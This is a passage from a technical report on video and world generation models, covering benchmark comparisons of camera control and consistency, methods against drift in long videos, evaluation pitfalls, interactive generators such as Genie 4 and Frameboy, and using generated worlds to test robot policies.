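| Genie 3 | 55.3 | 74.4 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 61.3 | 66.7 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 43.2 | 77.0 | 72.8 | 67.7 | 72.5 | 67.4 |
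| Cosmos3-Super | 27.9 | 79.0 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 74.6 | 63.7 |
| MiniMax H3 | 32.5 | 78.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 69.4 | 62.0 |

The three 3D consistency scores count for only 10% each of the overall score, while control and visual quality count for 25% each and stability over time for 20%. Averaging only the consistency scores would put Seedance 2.5 first, at 71.0. But consistency is easier to achieve when the camera barely moves, so a high consistency score means less when camera control is poor.

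High visual quality is weak evidence that a scene is consistent. The rank correlation between visual quality and average consistency was only 0.33 among the 19 models with camera or movement controls, and 0.21 among the text-driven models. Agreement between pairs of views isn't enough either. FantasyWorld, for example, ranked second of the 19 on matching features across views but second to last on the pixel score for reproducing the 16 withheld frames. The model with the highest pixel score had the worst agreement on depth, perhaps because blurred pictures are easier to reproduce.

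Long paths were much harder. On a simple forward and backward path, the 19 models' average score for keeping invented content fell from 66 in the short videos to 41 in the one-minute videos. For five of the leading models, the camera control score dropped by 27 points between the first and last five seconds of a one-minute video.

Lu and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank videos from six models in 90 cases. The human and automatic rankings of the models had correlations between 0.86 and 0.92 on every score. This supports the automatic rankings, but a comparison of only six models can't show that a small difference in score matters.

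Such a test doesn't always reproduce developers' results. Shen and colleagues found that GEN3C followed the camera path more accurately than their own Lyra 2.0, but Lyra 2.0 did better in Orbia. The two tests used different paths, and Lu and colleagues ran the faster version of Lyra 2.0.

### What the Atlas comparison measures

Lu and colleagues did not include Atlas, so the main evidence on its camera control is a comparison by its developer, World Labs. Each trial used one picture and one to three film-style camera movements, such as a pan or a crane shot. Outside raters chose the video that better followed the requested camera path. They preferred Atlas over Seedance 2.5 in 94% of cases, FLUX 3 in 93%, Happy Horse 1.1 in 86%, Gemini Omni Flash in 81% and MiniMax H3 in 75%.

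Atlas received the camera path as numbers, while its rivals received written instructions with film terms such as "pan left", which doesn't specify how many degrees to turn. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts, or prompts that combine text with other media, might improve camera following for some models. It used text because that is the most common way to describe camera movements. The comparison is therefore relevant to a film-maker choosing between these products as people normally use them, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the more precise instruction.

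Other tests suggest that the type of instruction matters a great deal. In Orbia, models with camera or movement controls averaged 57 on control, while text-driven models averaged 32. In *WorldExam* (2026), the best text-driven model scored 63 on camera control, while NeoVerse, which reconstructs the scene in 3D and projects it into each new view, scored 97. But two other models that received camera poses scored only 39 and 18, so Atlas must also use precise input well to get a good result.

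The rivals' inconsistent ranking is another reason for caution. MiniMax H3 did best against Atlas and Seedance 2.5 did worst, but in Orbia Seedance 2.5 scored higher than MiniMax H3 on control. Lu and colleagues wrote their instructions as timed scripts, such as "move right for 7.5 seconds, then left". The wording may have changed which model scored higher, or the raters may have responded to something besides the path.

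A fair test would include rivals that accept camera paths as numbers, such as Lyra 2.0 and SolarWM-H3. Text-driven models would get timed scripts, and their developers could improve the prompts on practice scenes. An outside group would choose the test scenes, publish the number of raters and trials, and hide which model made each video. It would also measure the path the camera actually took and have the camera return to its starting point, because a model can follow a path without keeping the scene the same.

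World Labs' second comparison measures depth, and Atlas's lead there is smaller. Its average error was 2.5%, compared with 2.9% for the best of five specialised models. Atlas's error ranged from 0.7% on one dataset to 6% on KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car. One rival did better than Atlas on one of the seven datasets. The test scores a 3D point for each pixel of the input pictures, so it covers only the inferred distances to visible surfaces, not the parts of the scene that no picture showed.

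### Ten steps away

When a generator turns a photograph into splats, a perfect match with that photograph proves very little about the geometry, because depth errors don't show from the original camera position.

Suppose a house front is 20 metres away, but the generator places it at 22 metres. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide that covers 70 degrees, the house appears about 2 pixels out of place when the camera is half a metre to the side of its original position, and 29 pixels out of place when it is about 7 metres to the side. If the generator got the distance of the neighbouring house right, a 29-pixel gap or overlap appears between the two houses.

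Published results show similar limits. *Sharp Monocular View Synthesis in Less Than a Second* (2025) plots the quality of Apple's SHARP and its rivals against distance from the original camera. SHARP was consistently the best within half a metre. According to Meta's *Research Update* on its WorldGen system, scenes that other methods build outwards from one viewpoint begin to degrade 3 to 5 metres from it. Meta was promoting a competing system and gave no measurements.

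Generators fail in different ways. *SemanticNVS* (2026) reports that, far from the input view, two generators strayed from the requested camera path and their content collapsed. A third, SEVA, stayed closer to the path but produced blurred and unrealistic images.

Returning the camera to its starting position can miss flaws elsewhere in the scene, because the input photograph already shows the starting view. In Orbia, GEN3C scored 81 on returning to the start but 64 on a withheld view from another position.

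To expose the fault, the tester needs a real place and photographs taken at measured distances:

1. Photograph the square from the starting point, then from 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 7 metres to the side, keeping the same house fronts in view.
2. Give the generator only the first photograph, and use one known length to set the scale of the result.
3. Draw the scene from each of the other positions and compare it with the real photograph, counting only surfaces that the first photograph showed.
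4. Plot the error against the distance.
5. For the invented parts, draw the same corner from two directions and check whether its surfaces line up.

If the error jumps between 2 and 4 metres, visitors should stay within 2 metres of the starting point. Going further requires more photographs. The test is worth repeating in other directions, because a scene that is accurate when the viewer moves sideways can still be wrong when they walk forward and look behind the first house.

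## How video generation reaches minutes and hours

A video generator has to make every second of footage, unlike a finished splat scene, which stays the same however long a visitor looks at it. Many open generators train on clips of only about five seconds. Developers have stretched these generators' output to several minutes, and some interactive systems run for an hour. Long runs are practical only if the amount of computation stays manageable and small errors don't build up.

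### Why long videos come in pieces

A diffusion model usually generates all the frames of a clip together. At each denoising step it uses attention, an operation in which every token of the video draws information from every other token. The attention work grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a clip 12 times longer takes 144 times the work. Viewers also have to wait for the whole clip before they can start watching, because all the frames finish at the same moment.

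The alternative is to generate the video in chunks, each of which attends only to itself and a limited number of earlier frames. *Hindsight Forcing* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator that works on compressed frames. The first compressed frame holds one ordinary frame and the others hold four each, so a five-second clip of 81 frames becomes 21 compressed frames, and a one-minute video of 957 frames becomes 240. Each chunk has three compressed frames and attends to a window of 12, made up of its own frames, those of the two chunks before it and those of the video's first chunk.

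| Video | Method | Pairs of compressed frames per denoising step |
|---|---|---|
| Five seconds | All at once | 21 × 21 = 441 |
| One minute | All at once | 240 × 240 = 57,600 |
| One minute | 80 chunks with a window of 12 | at most 240 × 12 = 2,880 |

Processing the video in chunks reduces the attention computation for one minute by a factor of 20. The computation also grows in proportion to the video's length instead of the square of its length, so ten minutes need ten times as much as one.

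The generator stores its internal codes for the frames in the window in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Frames outside the cache no longer influence the video. This causes the room changes that Lyra 2.0 tries to prevent.

### How drift starts

In the simplest form of training, the generator learns to continue real video, so the earlier frames it receives are always clean. In use, it has to continue its own output, which contains faults that the training video did not. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If one chunk comes out slightly too yellow, the next may continue the yellow and add a little more.

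A simple model shows why a short test can miss the problem. Let eᵢ be the error in chunk i, δ the new error that each chunk adds, and a the factor by which the generator passes on the error it inherits:

eᵢ = a · eᵢ₋₁ + δ

In the Hindsight Forcing setup, seven chunks make a five-second clip and 80 make a minute. With a = 1.05, the error is about 8δ after seven chunks and about 970δ after 80. With a = 0.9, it is about 5δ after seven chunks and never exceeds 10δ. Two generators that look similar after five seconds can therefore be very different after a minute. Real drift is less regular, but most remedies either teach the generator to correct inherited errors, which lowers a, or keep bad frames out of the cache.

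One early remedy, Diffusion Forcing, adds a random amount of noise to each frame during training so that the generator gets used to imperfect input. But this noise differs from the mistakes generators make, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Self Forcing* that models trained this way still accumulate errors.

### Training on the model's own output

Huang and colleagues have the generator produce a complete clip during training, with each chunk conditioned on the chunks it has already generated. The model's own errors therefore appear during training, where it can learn from them.

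No real video shows the correct continuation of a flawed clip, so training evaluates the clip as a whole. In the most common version, called distribution matching distillation, one network estimates how to make the clip look more like a strong "teacher" model's output, and a second estimates how to make it look more like the generator's own typical output. The difference between the two estimates gives the direction in which to change the clip.

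To limit computation, the generator uses only a few denoising steps, and each training round corrects one step per chunk. The finished model generates 17 frames per second on a single data-centre chip, with a delay of less than a second.

Self Forcing removes the mismatch only for the five-second length of the training clips. *Learning-to-Memorize* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Self Forcing's overall quality score on VBench-Long, a standard set of automatic measures, fell from 78.4 for 30-second videos to 75.2 at one minute, 71.5 at two minutes and 67.8 at four.

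Cui, Wu and colleagues, in *Self-Forcing++*, extended the training to longer videos. Their teacher can make only five seconds, but it can correct any five seconds taken from a longer video:

1. The generator makes a video much longer than five seconds, dropping old frames from the cache as it goes.
2. The software picks a short segment at random and adds noise to it.
3. The teacher restores the segment, and the generator learns from the correction.

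This produced videos up to 20 times as long as the teacher's, or about 100 seconds. With more computing power for training, the limit rose to 4 minutes 15 seconds. The generator gives every frame a position in time, and 4 minutes 15 seconds is 99.9% of the longest span the base model's positions can cover.

According to the project page for *Self-Forcing++*, objects that stay hidden for a long time still look different when they reappear, and even visible objects can change gradually. These faults are to be expected when the teacher model sees only five seconds at a time, because a coat that changes colour over two minutes looks normal in each five-second segment.

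The mismatch may not be the only cause of drift. According to *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), researchers have seen colour shifts and blurring even in systems that removed the mismatch.

### Early frames as anchors

Another remedy leaves the trained model alone and changes the contents of its cache. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rolling Sink*, start from the observation that the prompt stays the same during a run and every chunk begins from the same kind of noise. Only the cache changes, so they try to make it resemble the caches the model had in training. Their method has three parts:

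1. Most of the cache holds chunks from the first few seconds, when the generator was still reliable. These chunks are the anchors.
2. The software gives the anchors new positions in time, so that the model treats them as recent.
3. The anchors change as the video continues. The software moves through the early chunks forwards and then backwards, so the model doesn't keep receiving the same pictures.

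One recent chunk stays in the cache to keep the motion smooth. Rolling Sink needs no further training and changes the generator's speed by about 0.6%. Li and colleagues compared it with other methods that need no extra training, on one-minute and five-minute videos. Rolling Sink had the best average rank across 16 measures at both lengths and on both base models.

An average rank does not show the trade-offs between measures. On one of the base models, 78.6% of the one-minute clips from Rolling Sink had enough motion to pass the benchmark's test, compared with 98.9% for ∞-RoPE, a rival method. Li and colleagues also show a 30-minute run, but this is only one example.

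Anchors can cause a different kind of failure, in which old frames pull the video back towards its opening after the scene has moved on. In a bad case, the video repeats the early scene or stops moving. Zhu and colleagues show a video of the sun moving across the sky in which a second sun appeared when the long-term memory stayed fixed. They also tested Rolling Forcing, a generator trained with anchors. Its pictures stayed sharp, but only 36% of its one-minute videos had enough motion to pass, compared with 56% for their own method.

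Anchors therefore suit a scene that stays put, such as a speaker at a desk, better than a walk through a city.

### Training sharpness and coherence separately

Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking for Fast Long Video Generation* that making a video longer is different from raising an image's resolution, because a larger image adds detail to the same picture while a longer video has to add new events. Good long videos are also much scarcer than short ones. Models trained on a mixture of lengths tend to produce long videos that look softer and less lively.

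Part of the reason is the loss. Ordinary diffusion training reduces a squared error, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a walker reaches a fork and turns left in half of the real videos and right in the other half. The average is a blurred figure in the middle, which no real video contains. Cai and colleagues call this "mean seeking".

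A "mode-seeking" loss settles on one plausible outcome. With q the distribution of the generator's videos and p that of the teacher's, it is

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x) / p(x))

The loss is large if the generator often makes something that the teacher almost never makes. It is much smaller if the generator leaves out some of the teacher's options, for example by always turning left. The results are therefore sharp but less varied.

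A single output can't satisfy both losses, so Cai and colleagues' model has one shared network with two output parts. One part learns the structure of whole minutes from real long videos, using the squared error. The other uses the mode-seeking loss to match every five-second window to a short-video teacher, and it alone makes the final video. They report that automatic tests and human ratings show gains in sharpness, motion and long-range consistency. The model still attends to the whole minute at once, so its computation grows quadratically with video length, but it saves time by using fewer denoising steps.

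In *Rollout-Marginal Distillation for Long-Horizon Autoregressive Video Generation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a related conflict in training chunk-by-chunk generators. A teacher model that judges a whole clip favours smooth transitions. If the earlier chunks have turned green, a chunk with natural colours would cause a sudden jump, so the teacher's correction keeps some of the green.

Their teacher therefore scores each chunk on its own, although the generator uses earlier chunks to make it. In every chunk except the first, training corrects only the last denoising step, because the earlier steps set the motion and depend more on previous chunks. The video can still jitter where chunks meet, even if each chunk is good, so a second training stage scores whole clips again, with a lower learning rate.

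In tests on videos of about one minute, with 944 prompts and five videos per prompt, the method scored higher on every reported measure than Self Forcing and its later variant, Causal Forcing. None of the three systems used anchors, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training method. It doesn't show whether the new training works better than adding anchors to an old model. The paper also includes a 500-second example video, which was not part of the measurements.

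### Learned memory

Fixed cache rules keep the newest frames, the oldest frames or both. Learning-to-Memorize replaces these rules with a small network, the router, which scores each past frame by how useful it is to the next chunk. The video generator doesn't change.

Zhu and colleagues train the router by comparing two copies of the generator. One has the full history, and the other has only the frames that the router kept. With y and y* as the outputs of the reduced and full copies, the loss is

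loss = ‖y − y*‖² + share of frames kept + scores given to damaged frames

The first term rewards keeping the frames that matter, and the second rewards keeping few frames overall. For the third, the software adds random noise to some past frames so that the router learns not to rely on faulty ones.

During generation, the cache holds 21 compressed frames, 14 of them in long-term memory. Each frame's running score is the average of its previous running score and its newest score. A frame with a running score of 0.8 that now scores 0.4 drops to 0.6, so a single low score doesn't immediately remove it. New frames can enter long-term memory after surviving six steps, so the memory changes with the scene.

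At four minutes, Learning-to-Memorize scored 80.2 for quality, compared with 67.8 for Self Forcing, its base model, and 79.4 for LongLive, which was trained on longer videos. Its advantage over a good fixed rule is therefore small on this measure, although 52% of its videos had enough motion to pass, compared with 41% for LongLive.

Much of the gain seems to come from changing how the cache works, and less from the quality of the router's scores. On 30-second videos, Self Forcing scored 78.4 and the complete method 81.2. Replacing the router's scores with random ones gave 79.9, which kept more than half of the improvement. The router added only 0.7 seconds to the 79 seconds that a 30-second video took to generate.

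### More data did not stop drift

Training on more data often improves a model. Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization*, tested whether it also reduces drift. They collected 18,000 Minecraft gameplay sequences of 1,200 frames each and trained a video model on them with Diffusion Forcing. The model saw each sequence only once, so it couldn't memorise them through repetition. They saved copies of the model during training and had each copy generate long videos.

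They tracked the effective rank of the model's internal codes, which measures how many independent directions the codes use. If pᵢ is the share of the total strength that lies in direction i,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The rank is 4 when four directions are equally strong, but only about 1.2 when one has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each. In the generated videos, the rank dropped sharply at about the frame where the picture fell apart.

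The rank was highest after the model had seen about 10% of the data, and it declined in every later copy. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns to copy the last frame and so needs less and less information about the scene. Copying gives a good score in training because neighbouring frames in a game are often nearly identical. They conclude that drift is a structural limitation of this way of generating video and that collecting more recordings won't remove it.

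The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. In a single pass through the data, more data also means more training steps, so the test can't separate the two. A model that saw ten times as many different sequences in the same number of steps might behave differently. Imaging quality, a score that falls when frames are noisy, blurred or overexposed, neither improved overall nor declined steadily with training. The copies scored 46.2 after 4,000 steps, 33.8 after 8,000, 39.5 after 12,000 and 44.4 after 16,000. The test covers one game and a model that never trained on its own output.

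Chen and colleagues' remedy adds a term to the loss that makes the model spread its internal codes over more directions. After 16,000 steps, one version scored 72.1 on imaging quality, compared with 44.4 for ordinary Diffusion Forcing. Unlike the original model, it improved with further training. Adding one clean anchor frame instead raised the score only to 45.4.

### Longer passes and agents that make repairs

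Users of commercial generators can't change the training or the cache, but they can choose how to assemble a long video. One option is to use a generator that makes longer clips in a single pass. Seedance 2.5, a closed model from ByteDance, generates 30 seconds in one pass, and users can then extend the clip. If the model compares every part of the clip with every other part, a 30-second pass takes 36 times as much attention computation as a five-second pass.

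Longer passes mean fewer joins. A two-minute video needs four 30-second passes and three joins, or 24 five-second passes and 23 joins. Within a pass, the generator works on all the frames together, so it can keep the beginning and end consistent. After each join, it continues from its own output and can start to drift. Longer passes therefore delay drift but don't prevent it. They may also explain some of Seedance 2.5's high consistency scores in the Orbia benchmark, whose short cases last about 22 seconds and fit into one pass.

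A²RD uses an agent that plans the video, generates it segment by segment and repairs the segments that come out badly. The value of repairs depends on how many faults the agent finds. Suppose each segment has a 90% chance of being good. The chance that 12 in a row are good is 0.9¹² ≈ 28%. If the agent finds 80% of the faulty segments and regenerates each of them once, the chance that a segment is still faulty falls from 10% to

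0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 2.8%

and the chance that all 12 are good rises to about 71%. This takes only 8% more generation.

The calculation assumes that each segment is either good or bad, which suits faults such as a sixth finger or a missing person. Gradual drift is harder to catch, because each segment looks fine next to the one before it. The agent should therefore compare every segment with the original reference pictures. It can also plan a cut to a new shot that starts from clean references, so that earlier faults don't carry over.

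Longer passes and repairs are probably more practical today for making a finished two-minute film, because the user can reject a bad segment. Live video leaves no time to retry, so the generator itself has to resist drift.

### Quality plotted against time

A single score for a long video may not reflect the quality of its ending. Zhu and colleagues divided 30-second videos into six segments and measured how well each segment matched the prompt. The table shows the scores for four segments and the average of all six.

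| Method | 0–5 s | 10–15 s | 20–25 s | 25–30 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausVid | 24.6 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 22.1 | 22.9 |
| Self Forcing | 25.3 | 24.7 | 23.1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Deep Forcing | 25.3 | 24.5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 24.6 |
| Learning-to-Memorize | 25.3 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 24.8 |

Self Forcing has a higher average score than CausVid, an older generator, but a lower score in the last five seconds. Its score is still falling at the end, while CausVid's has almost levelled off. A tester who needs longer videos should pay more attention to the slope at the end than to the average.

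The one-minute test in Hindsight Forcing is a useful example of a fair comparison. An and colleagues had each method make one video for each of the first 128 prompts in a public set, with matched random seeds. Every video has 957 frames at 16 frames per second. Most of the methods make the videos in 80 chunks, although their training covered only seven, so the test measures how they perform far beyond their training length. The table gives some of the results on VBench-Long, where dynamic degree is the share of short clips with enough motion to pass.

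| Method | Background consistency | Imaging quality | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausVid | 96.6 | 59.2 | 44.2 |
| Self Forcing | 95.9 | 67.4 | 52.5 |
| SGF+ | 95.9 | 68.9 | 45.2 |
| Reward Forcing | 94.7 | 64.7 | 90.8 |
| Hindsight Forcing | 94.2 | 61.9 | 89.1 |
| Hindsight Forcing Long | 95.0 | 69.7 | 75.0 |

Of the nine methods tested, CausVid had the highest background consistency and the lowest imaging quality. In one example, its video turned bright yellow and overexposed after 15 seconds. The consistency measure did not detect this because it cuts each video into 30 two-second clips and compares frames only within a clip, so a clip that is equally yellow throughout counts as perfectly consistent.

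The test also shows that five-second results can be a poor guide to one-minute results. Hindsight Forcing trains each chunk partly on how well later chunks could continue from it. At five seconds, it had the highest total score of eight methods. At one minute, its imaging quality was the second lowest of nine, although its video looks good in the two example scenes that An and colleagues show. The "Long" version is trained the same way, except that each processor chooses its own denoising step to correct instead of all using the same one. With this change, imaging quality rose by almost eight points and motion fell by 14.

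Self Forcing's scores also differ between papers. At one minute, An and colleagues report a background consistency of 95.9 after adding an anchor to the method's cache, while Zhu and colleagues report 87.5 without the anchor.

### Motion and identity

A still photograph repeated for a minute would get nearly full marks for consistency, smoothness and lack of flicker. Generated videos that drift into near-stillness can also score well on these measures. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the share of Self Forcing videos with enough motion fell from 45% to 24% between 30 seconds and four minutes. Self Forcing's score for lack of flicker rose slightly, from 97.0 to 97.5, even though the pictures got much worse.

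Consistency scores therefore need a motion score next to them. But more motion isn't always better, since a portrait should be fairly still, and jitter or sudden jumps can also count as motion. To account for this, a tester can choose prompts that require a particular movement, such as a cyclist crossing the square from left to right, and check whether it happens.

Identity across cuts needs a separate test, because most automatic measures compare neighbouring frames, and a cut is supposed to change those. The tester can proceed as follows:

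1. Choose a person and two or three objects that appear in several shots.
2. Crop them from every shot and compare each crop with the first one, using image-recognition software.
3. Run the same comparison on pictures of different people who look alike, to see how high the score gets when the identity is wrong.
4. Plot the similarity against the shot number, and look at the worst shots by eye.

The third step matters because two men with beards and brown coats can get a high similarity score. Comparing every shot with the first, rather than the previous one, also reveals slow changes.

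Few published tests of long generators cover this. Zhu and colleagues used a second benchmark with prompts that describe several scenes, but they reported only the visual quality of single frames from it.

### What human-preference rankings measure

Human judges notice faults that automatic measures miss. In a preference test, people watch two videos made from the same prompt and choose the better one. A ranking turns many such choices into one number per model. A common method is the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

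P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A leads by 100 points, people should prefer A in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% if the ratings are equal. Each vote raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, and a surprising result changes them more.

The rating measures how often people prefer a model, but not by how much. If everyone sees the same tiny difference, the better model wins every time. A model that wins easily on landscapes and loses on people can have the same rating as one that is slightly above average on both. The rating also depends on who votes and which prompts they use. A ranking can't show whether either video was good enough, because voters have to choose one even when both are bad.

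Clip length is the main concern when viewers vote on which video model is better. If people compare ten-second clips from MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5, their votes don't measure the quality of the second minute of a longer video. Even when the videos are long, viewers may decide which one they prefer after a few seconds.

In Zhu and colleagues' human study, ten people each compared 30 pairs of videos, judging scene consistency, motion, the main subject's identity and overall quality separately. This gives more information than a single vote per pair, but the study was small. Participants preferred Learning-to-Memorize to Rolling Forcing in 79% of comparisons for overall quality and 76% for motion. The 300 comparisons covered four competing methods, or about 75 each, so the 79% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The true margin is wider, because one person's votes tend to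 resemble each other.

To compare how much two models drift over a long video, a tester can show people the first ten seconds of each model's video and, in a separate round, the last ten, without naming the models. If people prefer one model's video in the first round but the other's in the second, the first model has probably drifted more.

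## Worlds generated live, and their use for testing robots and agents

The long videos described so far follow a prompt or camera path that the user fixes in advance. In an interactive world, a person, robot or software agent sees the latest frames and decides what to do, and the generator produces the result. Such worlds can be used to test a robot's control program, which can fail there without breaking anything.

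### How actions enter the generator

An interactive generator predicts the next frames from the earlier frames and the actions so far. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, a study of generated worlds as robot tests, write the prediction as

ôₜ₊₁, …, ôₜ₊ₕ ~ M( · | o, s, a, l)

Here o, s and a are the frames, robot states and actions up to time t, l is the written instruction, M is the world model and h is the number of frames it generates at once. The sign ~ means M samples one possible future at random. The same action can therefore have different results in two runs, so a test needs repeated trials.

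Depending on the system, an action can be a camera movement, a key press, a typed sentence or a target position for a robot's arm. The way a system feeds the action to its network also matters. Ma and colleagues gave a small video generator robot actions in several ways and scored how closely the arm in the video followed the real arm's path. With no action input, the score was 0.158. Supplying the actions through attention, the way a generator usually receives text, raised it only to 0.162. The best method scored 0.353. It drew the intended arm position as a picture aligned with the video's pixels and joined it to the noisy video from the start of denoising.

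However sharp its pictures, a generator that ignores actions is useless for testing because good and bad control programs would get the same result.

### Frame rate and delay

At 15 frames per second, the generator has 1,000 / 15 ≈ 67 milliseconds to make each frame, and at 24 it has about 42. Developers meet these limits by using few denoising steps, lower-precision numbers and a limited memory of past frames.

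How soon a generated world responds to an action depends on how many frames the model generates at once, as well as on the frame rate. Generating one frame at a time lets each key press affect the next frame, but every frame needs its own denoising cycle. Generating a chunk of frames together is more efficient, but an action that arrives after a chunk has started has to wait for the next one. If a chunk covers 12 frames at 16 frames per second, that wait can be about three-quarters of a second.

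AMAP's ABot-World-0 generates frames in chunks. *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* (2026) reports up to 16 frames per second and a 1.2-second delay between an action and the first frame that responds to it. Someone walking through the world at 1.4 metres per second would cover about 1.7 metres before a command to stop took effect on screen.

That delay would spoil a fast game but not most robot tests, because the test software can pause the clock while the control program waits for frames or the generator waits for the next action. With the clock paused, slow generation makes the test take longer but doesn't change its result.

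### Places already left

The time budget also limits how many earlier frames the generator can attend to. Google's Genie 3 uses up to a minute of earlier detail to generate each frame, according to *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, in The Decoder. That is 1,440 frames at 24 frames per second. If a player leaves a key on a table and comes back two minutes later, the frames that showed the key no longer influence the picture.

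Frameboy, the live version of World Labs' Atlas, starts from pictures with known camera positions. The pictures define the scene, so they should remain available wherever the user goes. ABot-World-0 stores reference pictures of the player's character, which help keep the character's appearance constant but not the appearance of the rooms.

The same limit affects robot tests in which an object goes out of sight. For example, a robot might put a cup in a cupboard, clean the counter and then fetch the cup. The tester should measure how long the cup stays hidden and check separately that the generator can keep a hidden object in place for that long.

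### Genie 4 and its limits

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Users move with the keyboard and can type instructions during a session to change the weather or add a character. Google opened the model to developers on 19 November, with video at 720p and 24 frames per second. The Italian site LSDI notes that this announcement contained no comparative benchmarks.

Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists several limits that matter to a tester:

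- Objects and details can drift as a session gets longer, after several complex edits or as the user moves around. This weakens tests that depend on an object staying in place.
- Interactions between several independent agents are still a research problem, which is a concern for anyone testing a delivery robot in a crowd.
- The model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, so a shop owner can't assume that a generated copy matches the shop.
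- Legible text often appears only if the user's description contains it. A robot that has to read labels would need them all written out in advance.
- A session lasts a few minutes.

Genie 4 doesn't offer longer sessions than Genie 3. *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, in The Indian Express, reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. But *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) had already described that model as consistent for a few minutes, and Google's *Genie 4 is now available* recommends Genie 3 for longer runs, with up to three minutes per generation. In the Orbia benchmark, however, Genie 3 did poorly at keeping invented content the same.

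Google has also tried Genie 4 with robots. In its example, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. Genie 4 also determines how the arm moves, so a caption such as "pick up the cup" may produce a successful grasp that no real robot program could perform. This kind of test can examine the plan but not the robot's motor control.

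### Frameboy, ABot-World-0 and SolarWM

World Labs, now part of the chipmaker AMD, released *Frameboy* on 5 November 2026. It streams up to 15 frames per second from cloud servers to a browser. The user controls the camera, so a robot could practise finding its way through a scene, but it couldn't push or lift anything. Frameboy needs a powerful server, and World Labs concedes that it is more expensive than drawing a scene locally.

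ABot-World-0 shows that such a system can also run on a consumer graphics card. It produces 720p video on a single NVIDIA RTX 5090, using about 19 gigabytes of its memory. It learned from commercial games, simulators and internet videos, with every action converted to key presses. Running the system locally keeps a company's test scenes private, but key presses are too coarse to control a robot hand.

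Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about length in *SolarWM*. They trained four models with between 5 and 33 billion weights on five-second sequences, and report interactive runs lasting from minutes to hours without anchors or any training on longer video. They describe the training as simple, with most of it done while the model can attend to the whole clip, followed by short stages that teach it to generate forwards in time and from its own output.

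The largest SolarWM model ranked first on the Orbia benchmark, but Orbia's longest cases last one minute, so they can't show whether a street looks the same after an hour. Testers who need a long run should repeat the revisit test every few minutes.

SolarWM will probably also do worse on a busy square than on an empty one because of its training data. Huang and colleagues removed people and vehicles from 543,000 clips, because these move in ways that the camera path doesn't explain. Their captions for all 1.43 million clips also leave out people, animals and actions.

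### Testing a robot step by step

A policy is the program that turns a robot's camera images and an instruction into movements. Running 2,500 real trials of the policy OpenVLA took 100 hours of human work, according to Ma and colleagues. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation* (2025) reports that conventional simulators are widely used for training, but developers rarely rely on them for evaluation because a policy that succeeds in simulation often fails on the real robot.

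At Google DeepMind, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested policies for a two-armed robot in worlds made by Veo 2, a video generator they had trained further on robot footage. Their work shows the full procedure:

1. Rebuild or generate the setting. They started each run with real pictures from the robot's four cameras. World Labs (2026), which the robotics company SceniX joined in July, instead turns one physical task into many simulated worlds that testers can control and reuse.
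2. Vary it. An image editor changed the picture from the overhead camera by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. A second model produced matching pictures for the other three cameras.
3. Run the policy in a closed loop. The policy chooses its next second of movement from the current frames, the generator shows the result, and the policy chooses again from the new frames.
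4. Score every run. People watched the videos and marked each one as a success or a failure. The scorers shouldn't know which policy they are watching.
5. Check the scores against real trials that begin from the same positions. The researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real cloths and toys for this purpose.

### How closely the results agree

Choromanski and colleagues compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They ran more than 1,600 real trials over the whole project. The generated trials ranked the eight versions accurately but had lower success rates than the real ones.

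For the best policy, the generated trials also ranked the four kinds of change correctly by difficulty. Extra toys did the least harm, a new background did more, and an unfamiliar object did the most. The correlation between generated and real success rates was 0.86, but this rests on only a handful of conditions, so it is weak evidence by itself. The videos also helped diagnose failures. For example, when asked for an unfamiliar pink brush, the policy reached for a familiar banana.

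The system had clear failures. In one run, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Contact with small objects was unreliable, and the episodes lasted only eight seconds.

Besides correlation, the researchers used a measure of ranking mistakes called the mean maximum rank violation. For n policies with real success rates R,

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · Vᵢⱼ

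where Vᵢⱼ is 1 if the generated trials put policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Swapping two policies with real rates of 60% and 58% adds very little. Swapping 80% and 30% adds a lot. The value for the four kinds of change was 0.06.

Newer studies report higher agreement. *PlayWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compare generated trials with real ones. *DreamTrue* (2026) and *PrimeSim* (2026) compare them with trials in a conventional simulator. This takes fewer resources but can't reveal errors that the simulator shares with the generated world.

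| Source | Compared with | Size of the test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Real robot | One policy under four kinds of change | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | Real robot | 20 real and 50 generated trials per policy | 0.88 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robot | Six policies, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |
| *DreamTrue* | Simulator | Four policies, 240 action sequences in total | 0.94 (rank) |
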